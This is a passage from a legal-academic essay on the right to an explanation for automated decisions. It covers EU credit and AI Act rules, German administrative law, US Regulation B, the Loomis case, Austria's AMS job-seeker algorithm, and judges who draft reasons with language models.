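EU countries have had to apply a new Consumer Credit Directive since 20 November 2026. If a lender's creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data, Article 18(8) allows the consumer to ask for a clear explanation, give her own view and ask the lender to review the decision. Górski points out that the directive's threshold is lower than the GDPR's, because automated processing only has to be "involved". A bank can no longer avoid explaining a score by showing that an employee seriously considered overruling it.

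The explanation must cover the logic and risks of the processing, as well as its significance and effects on the decision. Most of this concerns how the decision was produced, and knowing that can give the consumer a reason to demand a justification. Article 18(3) allows lenders to consider only relevant and accurate information about the consumer's income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances, and the information must also be necessary and proportionate. If Ms Brandt learns that the bank counted her postcode, she can ask whether a postcode is an economic circumstance.

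Górski complains that the meaning of "logic" is unclear here. It could mean a notice that the bank used AI, a list of the data, or a set of formulas. Under the similar wording of the GDPR, an appeal court in Amsterdam and Austria's Federal Administrative Court accepted as sufficient the weights a system gives to its factors across all cases. Such weights can mislead an applicant, because income might count for half of the score on average even though a gap in her credit history decided her case. These rulings are hard to reconcile with *Dun & Bradstreet*, in which the CJEU recognised a right to an explanation of both the result and the mechanism.

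### Article 86 and its two dates

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act contains a broader right (European Commission, AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). It lets people ask about decisions that an organisation made on the basis of the output of certain high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness or eligibility for public benefits. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only where no other EU law already provides it, so it matters less to Ms Brandt than to someone whose welfare official made the decision herself after consulting a risk score.

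The organisation has to explain "the role of the AI system in the decision-making procedure", which is part of how the decision was reached. It must also explain "the main elements of the decision taken", which could mean either the considerations that led to the refusal or the grounds that support it. On the second reading, an office could cite a missing bank statement when the refusal was really based on a risk score. But it would still have to disclose the score's role, which makes a pretext harder to maintain.

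Article 86 has formally been in force since 2 August 2026, but most likely nobody can use it before December 2027. Amendments to the Act came into force a week before Article 86 was due to apply. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, they left that date unchanged but postponed the rules that define high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 for systems of this kind. No system counts as high-risk until those rules apply, according to a Council of the EU working document on the proposed amendments.

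Some people will have to wait longer, because the amended Act applies to high-risk systems already in use on that date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless, but private companies have no such deadline for old systems they keep unchanged. The amendments were part of a larger package that included changes to the GDPR. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the rest of the package had not yet become law.

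The European consumer organisation BEUC wants the Commission to issue guidelines before people can use the right to explanation. *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (BEUC, 2026) argues that companies should provide explanations without waiting for a request, and that these should enable people to recognise discrimination and other violations. It also argues that a company that thinks it owes no explanation should have to say why within a short deadline. BEUC bases much of this on *Dun & Bradstreet*, which concerned a different right. The comparison is reasonable because both rights help people challenge decisions, but no court has yet established that the same standard applies to both.

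### German authorities without an official

Since 2017, § 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act has allowed authorities to leave a decision entirely to a machine if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment (room to judge for itself whether a legal condition is met). In these cases the law should allow only one result, as it did for Mr Keller, the tenant with no defence. A court can check that result against the facts and the statute, so it matters less how the authority reached it.

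This helps to explain a much older exemption in § 39(2). An authority need not give reasons for decisions that it issues in large numbers or with the help of automatic equipment, unless the circumstances of the case call for them. Someone who receives a routine fee notice can usually see why she has to pay. But if the authority refuses a benefit because the applicant fails one of six conditions, she can't tell which one from the refusal alone, so her case will normally call for reasons.

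The code that welfare offices follow is less strict about which decisions can be automated. Section 31a of its tenth book allows an office to automate a decision completely if nothing about the case requires an official to handle it, and it does not expressly exclude discretionary decisions. But the office must consider important facts from the applicant that the automated procedure would miss, and anyone who receives an automated decision without reasons can demand them within a year.

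If she does, the office must state the grounds that led to its decision, even though no official considered her case. These are most sensibly read as the conditions the program checked and found unmet, since the authority chose those conditions. If the program refused her application because of her age and checked nothing further, the letter should therefore give her age as the reason, even if her savings would also have justified a refusal. The duty is harder to fulfil with a model that learned its own criteria from past cases, because nobody at the office chose them.

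### The factors an American lender actually used

Regulation B, which implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, has the clearest rule on whether stated reasons must reflect how a decision was reached. A lender that refuses credit must give the applicant specific principal reasons or tell her that she can request them. It may not write only that she failed to reach the required score. According to the official interpretation, the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If a loan officer decided without a scoring system, the reasons must relate to factors that the officer actually reviewed.

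In the interpretation's example, the lender must name the age of the applicant's car if it was a principal reason for the refusal, even though the applicant may not see what it has to do with repaying a loan. The lender does not have to explain how or why the car's age counted against her. Regulation B therefore requires the lender to give part of an account of how the decision was produced, but no justification for it. This is almost the reverse of Neumann's view that a judgment need only give a justification.

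Even so, lenders have some choice about which factors to name. For systems that award points, the interpretation suggests two methods. The lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who just passed, or with the average among all applicants. Suppose she has 10 points for income and 10 for time in her job. If people who just passed average 20 and 15, she falls furthest behind them on income. If all applicants average 22 and 30, she falls furthest behind them on time in her job. The lender can lawfully give either reason, although they suggest different ways to improve her chances. Shapley values depend similarly on the choice of baseline.

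In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which is responsible for the regulation, said in a circular that lenders may not use a system so complex that they cannot identify the specific reasons for a refusal. The Bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents in May 2025. But lenders' basic duty comes from the regulation and its official interpretation, so it does not depend on any circular.

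### A secret score in a criminal court

American law required less when a judge used a risk score to help decide a prison sentence. Prosecutors in Wisconsin had linked Eric Loomis to a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to fleeing a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge received a report in which COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending, rated Loomis high-risk on every scale. The judge mentioned these ratings when he sentenced Loomis to six years in prison. The company that sold COMPAS would not reveal how the program weighed its factors.

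In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence. It noted that he could check the answers and public records used to calculate his risk score, and that the score had not been decisive. Under the ruling, judges may not use such scores to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and they must explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Reports containing the scores must warn judges about the limits of these scores, including that the method is secret and that the program may rate too many members of minorities as high-risk.

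The court therefore relied mainly on the judge's justification. If his other reasons supported the sentence, neither he nor Loomis needed to know how COMPAS had produced the score. The judge had said at a later hearing that he would have imposed the same sentence without the score. He may have been right, but this was a prediction about his own mind. Having read and mentioned the score, he could easily have been influenced by it without noticing, as people were by the arbitrary example sentences in the war crimes experiments.

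The two American rules are hard to reconcile. An applicant refused a car loan can learn which factors in the bank's scoring system counted most against her, but Loomis could not learn this about a score that the judge discussed when sentencing him to prison.

### Górski's case for justification

Górski thinks lawyers have let engineers define what an explanation is. In his view, a technical explanation describes the machine's context of discovery. He argues that nobody expects a judge to provide a record of her neurons firing or her mind wandering, so an applicant should not have to accept the equivalent from a machine. He wants what he calls "justifiable AI", in which the lender sets out the facts, the relevant legal and contractual provisions, and an argument that connects them to the refusal.

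Górski compares the scoring agency to an expert witness. A Polish judge may follow an expert's opinion and usually does, but she can't give the opinion as her only reason. A bank should likewise have to explain why the score supports a refusal. Górski also cites research, some of it his own, in which lawyers saw passages of text that a program had marked as important for its classification. The lawyers did not know what to do with these passages, because they were used to evidence and arguments. A bank customer would probably find a list of weights no easier to use.

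This is a strong argument against sending people a model's weights, but the CJEU had already ruled that providing a complex formula is not enough. The argument is weaker against telling Ms Brandt that her postcode counted. Telling her that is more like reporting that a judge considered the defendant's accent than describing the judge's neurons. It identifies something the system used against her, and she can object to it without knowing any mathematics. Górski treats both the weights and the postcode as discovery, which makes useful information about the postcode seem as dispensable as the weights.

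He does not really want to drop it, since he asks for a legal justification as well as a technical explanation. He also suggests that a language model, constrained by a layer of logical rules, could draft the justification from the applicant's file and the output of explanation tools. This would connect the justification to the computation if the tools identify the right factors.

### Restraining someone who is not there

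Wasserman Rozen and colleagues are more sceptical about the whole project. Besides better decisions, the chance to contest them and respect for people, they list a fourth purpose of giving reasons, which is to strengthen the decider's authority. They argue that explanation tools serve only this purpose well:

1. The law requires reasons mainly to restrain human judgement.
2. The restraint works because people deliberate, care about their reputation and want to avoid a reversal on appeal.
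3. A machine that produces predictions does none of this, and the explanation usually comes after the prediction.
4. The explanation can still make the result seem legitimate and persuade people to accept it.
5. A right to an explanation could therefore make automated decisions more acceptable without making them better, and may sometimes do more harm than good.

Wasserman Rozen and colleagues support this with the history of the tools. Developers originally wanted to understand their systems to find errors and improve them. Companies later offered explanations to the public as well, partly to build trust. A developer who discovers a strange factor can change the system, but a customer can only complain about it. They also worry that fluent language models will make it easier to manipulate people.

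A duty to give reasons can still restrain people when a decision is automated, because people at the bank choose the data, test the system and decide whether to use it. If they know that every refused applicant will learn that her postcode counted, they may remove it before the first customer applies. That would change how the bank treats everyone, whereas an official who has to give reasons can change her mind about one case. The duty has this effect only if the bank must name the factor its system actually used. If the bank may give any reasonable-sounding justification, its managers have no reason to reconsider using the postcode.

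Contesting decisions is also more promising than they suggest. The Austrian customer's information was poor, but it contradicted the refusal, which helped her show that something was wrong. Their warning about authority is still serious, because an explanation that fits the refusal perfectly will make most people give up, whether or not it is accurate.

### Four letters to Ms Brandt

The table below compares statements that Ms Brandt's bank could write, applying the American rule as if she lived in the United States.

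| What the bank writes | Enough under *Dun & Bradstreet*? | Enough under Regulation B? |
|---|---|---|
| "Your income and your postcode each contributed 50% to the refusal." | Doubtful, because she cannot tell how the two worked together | Yes, it names both factors |
| "With an income of €2,500, we would have accepted you." | Doubtful, because she cannot tell that the bank used her postcode | No, it omits a principal reason |
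| "After rent and living costs, your income is too low to cover the instalments." | No, the system made no such calculation | No, it omits a principal reason |
| "We refuse people who earn under €2,500 and live in a postcode where many customers have failed to repay. You meet both conditions. We count the postcode because it has helped us to predict unpaid loans." | Probably | Yes |

The letter about rent and instalments looks the most like a legal justification. It applies a sensible standard to her circumstances, and an official who checked her budget might find every word true. But suppose the bank accepted a neighbour with the same income, rent and loan because his postcode is safe. Then the bank evidently does not refuse everyone with that budget, and the letter omits the postcode, which made the difference.

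If the bank refused everyone with that budget, Ms Brandt would be in Mr Keller's position. She would be refused the loan however the system weighed her postcode, and the justification would do her little harm. Because the bank lends to her neighbour, her position is closer to that of Ms Lind, who lost her flat in a case that could have been decided either way. Ms Brandt cannot tell from the letter which position she is in.

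If Ms Brandt's postcode stands in for ethnic origin, she may have a claim for indirect discrimination, but she won't think of it if she believes that her rent was the problem. BEUC quotes the legal scholar Margot Kaminski, who argues that people need to see which factors went into a decision to use a right against discrimination. A justification that leaves out the unlawful factor can therefore keep people from using that right, even if the person who wrote it was sincere. For example, an employee who received only the refusal and Ms Brandt's budget might honestly conclude that the budget explained the refusal.

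The letter that states the bank's rule avoids this and also lets her challenge the rule. She can reply that the bank should judge her by her own record rather than her neighbours', or that Article 18(3) does not allow it to count a postcode. She could not have made either argument in response to the letter about her rent. Górski is right that she needs the bank's reason for using the factor, but she first needs to know what the factor was, and the reason has to be about that factor.

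A real scoring model may use hundreds of factors, so a bank could rarely state its rule in one sentence. It would have to select the factors that made the most difference, and it would have some discretion in choosing them. No letter could show Ms Brandt whether the bank's use of postcodes puts an ethnic minority at a disadvantage. That requires comparing the bank's decisions about many applicants, and only the bank, a court or a supervisory authority is likely to have the records.

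## When a person and a machine share the deciding and the writing

The welfare official refused the application and wrote the letter herself, but many offices and courts now divide this work between a person and a machine. A program may score an applicant before an official decides and writes the reasons, or a judge may decide a case and have a language model draft the judgment. Either way, the text can leave out a decisive factor even if nobody means to hide it.

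### A number on the adviser's screen

In 2015 Austria's public employment service, the AMS, commissioned a program to estimate how likely job seekers were to find work. Schmees chose it as his main example because it is fairly simple and researchers have studied it closely. Suppose it assesses Ms Huber, an invented job seeker who is 50 and has been out of work for ten months:

1. The program finds earlier job seekers who resemble her in characteristics such as age and health, using social insurance records and the service's own files.
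2. It works out what share of them found work. This share is her estimated chance.
3. It puts her in the high group if she is likely to find work within about half a year, in the low group if she is unlikely to find it within two years, and otherwise in the middle group.

According to Doris Allhutter and colleagues, whose research Schmees draws on, the cut-offs were 66% for the high group and 25% for the low group. The program gives Ms Huber a 24% chance of finding work within two years, so she is in the low group. The service planned different support for each group, and the government mainly wanted its employment programmes to work better for the middle group.

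An adviser was supposed to make the final assessment. Her screen showed the program's estimate, which she could not edit, and below it a field for her own. She could accept the program's estimate without writing anything more, but had to give reasons if she disagreed.

Schmees thinks this arrangement favoured the program. The estimate was on the screen from the start, and people who lack clear information tend to stay close to the first figure they see. Advisers were also short of time, and one who wrongly overruled the program might be held responsible. Schmees quotes the legal scholar Krause, who observed that the system's "second opinion" often becomes a first opinion.

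The duty to give reasons added to this pressure because it applied only to advisers who disagreed with the program. An adviser who doubted the 24% could avoid the extra work by not voicing her doubts.

### Whether the adviser or the program decides

Austria's data protection authority banned the system in August 2020, partly because advisers might adopt the estimates routinely. The employment service challenged the ban in court and won, lost on appeal, and won again before the Federal Administrative Court on 1 September 2025. According to Eurofound's *Austrian court BVwG rules public employment service AMS algorithm complies with GDPR* (2025), the court confirmed that advisers had kept full authority to decide. PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22* says the court cited the advisers' training, their express permission to correct the estimate,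 and the personal interview that always preceded their assessment. But the service had already had to delete the system's data, and VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* says the project is definitively over.

Knowing that people may overrule a program tells us little about how often they do. Schmees had supported this objection to the first judgment, in which the court inferred from internal guidelines that the advisers made the decisions. The judges in the SCHUFA case had better evidence, a finding that low scores almost always led to a refusal. The Austrian system was never used nationwide, so nobody can say how often its advisers would have disagreed with it.

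Poland used a similar system for several years from 2014. A program assigned each unemployed person to one of three profiles, and officials could change the assignment. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, reported that they did so in fewer than one in 100 cases. A forecast about people's working lives is unlikely to be right 99% of the time, though the program may usually have been right.

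Bail judges do not follow recommendations this closely, but recommendations can still influence them. Alex Albright compared Kentucky bail decisions made with and without an explicit recommendation, and found that lenient recommendations made judges more lenient in borderline cases. Albright suggests that a recommendation protects a judge's reputation if a released defendant commits another crime. Schmees attributes a similar motive to advisers. In a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, Eli Ben-Michael, Kosuke Imai and colleagues (2025) found that a program's recommendations did not make decisions about cash bail more accurate. Giving a person the final say therefore does not guarantee that the person and the program together decide better than the person would alone.

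### Choices that never reach the letter

Suppose the adviser agrees with the estimate and writes that Ms Huber will not get a training course because her chances of finding work are low. This is the adviser's real reason, so the letter is honest. But it leaves out most of what produced the 24% and doesn't explain why 24% counts as low.

| Choice made before the interview | Effect on Ms Huber |
|---|---|
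| The program sorts ages into three classes, and the oldest begins at 50 | A year earlier, it would have compared her with a younger group |
| Nobody can enter the high group from the ninth month of unemployment | She cannot be in it, whatever her qualifications |
| The cut-off has no margin for uncertain cases | One percentage point puts her in the low group, although the estimate could easily be off by more |
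| Where a group is too small, the developers combine it with others | Some of the people in her comparison group may not resemble her much |
| Only past outcomes count | If employers suddenly need people like her, her estimate stays the same until the next update |

Schmees calls such choices *upstream decisions*. Some have obvious political importance. Allhutter and colleagues found, for example, that the program considered care duties only for women. The employment service designed the system with a private research company, and probably no one can now find out exactly who decided what.

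The service gave advisers short texts about which characteristics had influenced an estimate. The developers used a separate statistical model for these texts, while the estimate itself came from a comparison with earlier job seekers. The texts were therefore post-hoc explanations, and they could make a correlation look like a cause. About a third of job seekers got no explanation because their records were incomplete. Immigrants, young people and those with interrupted careers were especially likely to be in this group.

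Wiener Zeitung's *Jedem Arbeitslosen das Seine?* ("To Each Unemployed Person Their Own?") points out that long before the program, employment offices sorted people into target groups, such as older job seekers or people returning to work. Each group implied a forecast about its members' chances, which nobody had debated. The program turned such assumptions into percentages, which were easier to examine and criticise than an adviser's unspoken belief that people over 50 were hard to place.

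### A duty to disclose upstream decisions

Schmees argues that German authorities have to disclose upstream decisions. He derives this duty from Article 19(4) of Germany's constitution, which guarantees access to the courts for anyone whose rights a public authority violates. His argument can be put in four steps:

1. Courts can protect people effectively only if the people affected and the judges can recognise what might have made a decision unlawful.
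2. This is one reason why authorities must keep proper files and give reasons.
3. When a program helps to decide, earlier choices can largely settle the result, and the individual file may not record them.
4. The authority must therefore disclose those choices as well.

Schmees mainly wants authorities to document who took part in each step of building and introducing a system, and under what conditions. He does not ask for complete transparency. People could not normally sue over a decision made during these steps on its own, but a court would look at the documentation when someone challenged the final decision. In areas especially sensitive for fundamental rights, he suggests the law could make decisions automatically unlawful if the authority had not documented the system properly.

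Schmees finds support in a 2023 judgment of the Federal Constitutional Court on automated data analysis by the police. The court told legislators to ensure that the authorities set out their criteria in general terms, document them reliably and publish them. But it derived this requirement from the limits on interfering with personal data, and did not examine what Article 19(4) requires. Schmees's general duty is a plausible extension of the judgment, but the court has not adopted it.

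With such documentation, Ms Huber's lawyer could find the rule about the ninth month and challenge it. The documentation could still misrepresent how the service made its choices. For example, the service might record that a 25% cut-off gave the most accurate forecasts but leave out that a higher one would have saved money on courses. Schmees asks for a description of the upstream decisions and treats a duty to justify them as optional, so his proposal would need some protection against descriptions tidied up later. Notes made at the time of the decision, including the cut-offs the service rejected, would be harder to tidy up.

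Disclosure also has to reach the people affected. A document on a website will not help Ms Huber if she doesn't know it concerns her, but her letter could easily include her estimate (24%) and the limit (25%). She might still lose, because German courts may let a discretionary decision stand if a poor forecast made it merely unwise.

### Judges who use language models

When a person decides and a language model drafts the reasons, the missing information is mostly about the person. Hendrickx cites a 2024 UNESCO survey covering more than 90 countries. Over 40% of the judges surveyed had used some kind of algorithmic system for work, but only 6 to 9% used ChatGPT or another chatbot daily or weekly. The survey's title refers to "judicial operators", a wider group than judges, so the figures may not describe judges precisely. They are also about two years old, and regular use is probably more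 common now.

Judges have used these tools for different tasks. In 2023 a Colombian judge asked ChatGPT legal questions in a case about medical costs for an autistic child. A Dutch court consulted it about facts it needed to calculate damages. An American appeal judge asked it what "physically restrained" ordinarily means, because the outcome of a robbery case depended on the phrase. An Indian judge used a summary of case law from ChatGPT to help justify refusing bail to a man accused of murder.

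A judge of the English Court of Appeal had ChatGPT summarise an area of law and put the result in his judgment. He said he already knew the answer and could recognise the text as acceptable. Checking a draft against what one already knows is about the safest way to use it, but a judge who needs help because the law is unfamiliar can hardly do that. Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025), in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, mention a more ambitious Dutch pilot in which language models help judges write verdicts in criminal cases.

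### Drafts that always write

A language model will almost always produce a text, even where a judge might find that an opinion "won't write". Suppose the welfare official asks one to write a letter refusing the application with the four-month-old bank statement. Within seconds she has a paragraph explaining that a recent statement must reflect the applicant's present circumstances, which a four-month-old one cannot do. When she wrote the letter herself, she stopped at the word "recent", but now she may read past it without noticing that the rules set no limit on a statement's age.

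The official can still learn of the gap if the model has access to the rules and flags that they set no limit. The model might flag it more reliably than a tired official would notice it. But a warning that comes with a finished refusal is easy to dismiss, especially if the applicant made a bad impression on her.

She can also test the draft by reading it critically, although it may already have influenced her. In 2023 Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked about 1,500 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some used a language-model writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. Their texts and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards shifted towards that side. These participants had no case to decide and no professional duty to be impartial, so judges might resist the influence better. But leaving the writing to another person made the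 judges in Liu's study more biased, and leaving it to a model could easily have the same effect.

Researchers could test this directly by having some judges write their own reasons and others edit a model's draft, then checking whether an irrelevant detail influences the second group more. They should also vary whether the judges choose a result before seeing the draft, since a draft they see first may influence the result itself.

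Drafts can also settle questions that the judge never considered. If the judge tells a model only that the driver in Oldfather's example should win, the draft has to rest on a finding that the driver was careful, that the injured person was careless, or both. Later courts may rely on that ground even though the judge never chose it.

### When reasons cost nothing

Finding reasons for a result that the law barely supports used to take skill, or at least hours of work. The judge who pitied Mr Keller gave up because she could find no ground for letting him keep his flat. With a language model, she might get a persuasive draft that stretches a rule about hardship or cites a decision that doesn't exist. An appeal court would probably correct the judgment, but she would have missed the warning she got when she couldn't write it herself.

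There were always acceptable reasons for either outcome in Ms Lind's case, and her judge can now have a machine write both judgments within a minute. If he dislikes her accent, he no longer needs to spend an afternoon working out the argument against her. A well-written judgment is therefore weaker evidence than before that he worked through the case at all.

Decisions can also improve when a model makes reasons easier to write. If a model had drafted the AMS advisers' reasons for disagreeing with the program, they would no longer have saved work by agreeing with it. Ms Lind's judge could ask a model for the strongest judgment in her favour and the strongest against her before making up his mind, which few courts could have asked their staff to write in every case. He might then see that she could pay in monthly instalments, an option he would otherwise have found only by chance while writing.

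Reading drafts for both sides, like writing reasons, may help a judge mainly before he has committed himself. A judge who has already decided will probably request only the draft that supports his decision.

### The comparison with law clerks

Judges were signing their clerks' drafts long before language models existed, and few people think this makes the judgments invalid. Defenders of machine drafting can therefore argue that it only replaces one assistant with another, and that a judge who checks and signs the text is responsible for it either way.

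Comparing the model to a law clerk is fair as far as responsibility is concerned, but a clerk who struggles with an opinion for three days can tell the judge that the result seems wrong. A model can give the same warning, but the judge may have to ask for it, and a draft produced in ten seconds gives no sign that the argument was difficult. The judge may also know from experience which arguments a particular clerk tends to overlook. A clerk's mistakes mostly affect one judge's work, whereas a widely used model could introduce the same mistake in many courts.

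Judges' long use of clerks doesn't prove that delegating the writing is harmless. If judges lose something when clerks write for them, they still lose it when a machine does.

Clerks use these tools too. In October 2025 two American federal judges, Julien Neals and Henry Wingate, told the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee how they had come to issue orders with serious errors. An intern in Neals's office had used ChatGPT, and a law clerk in Wingate's had used the AI tool Perplexity. In both cases the draft went out before the usual review. A judge may therefore believe that an assistant has worked through the arguments when the assistant has only passed on a machine's text.

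Instructing a language model can leave better evidence of how a judge decided than talking to a clerk, which usually leaves no record. If the judge types "dismiss the claim and find a ground for it", the court's system can store the instruction, which shows that he chose the result before he had the reasons. Ms Lind would like to see the instruction in her case, but courts have good reasons to keep drafts confidential, and judges might switch to private accounts if they expected their instructions to be published. Researchers could study such records with the names removed to learn how often judges ask for a draft before deciding and how often the draft changes the result.

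### What judges have to disclose

Existing rules mostly leave the use of AI to the judge. Guidance for judges in England and Wales, first issued in December 2023, holds them personally responsible for the text but does not generally oblige them to disclose that they used AI. Ukraine revised its code of judicial ethics in September 2024 to permit judges to use it. The European Court of Human Rights requires national courts to answer the arguments that could decide a case, but it sometimes allows a higher court to adopt the lower court's reasons. A competent machine draft could satisfy that standard, because it concerns the answer the parties receive and not who wrote it.

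Metikoš and van Domselaar note that the GDPR's right to an explanation would cover a robot judge but not a human judge with a machine assistant, although the SCHUFA ruling may extend it to cases where the judge draws strongly on a machine's recommendation. Article 86 of the AI Act will offer more protection once it applies, because it includes systems that help judges research and interpret the facts and the law. It is less clear whether it includes a general chatbot that a judge uses only to polish a judgment.

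They also ask whether explanations of such systems must be faithful or need only be plausible. The Brazilian system INACIA, for example, uses a language model to sort cases by whether they have a basis in law and then to explain the classification. If a judge copies an explanation that is only plausible, the parties will not learn what led the model to its recommendation or why the judge accepted it.

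Hendrickx thinks that generative AI can both strengthen and weaken the legitimacy of judgments. She suggests training judges to understand the tools and considers a stricter duty to state reasons, though she acknowledges its limits. Ms Lind would learn very little from a note that the judge used AI, so such a duty would have to require more. She would want to know whether the judge had decided before he asked for the draft, and whether the draft contained grounds he had not already thought of. He could answer the first question if he kept a record. The second is harder, because after reading a persuasive draft he may sincerely believe that its reasons were his own.
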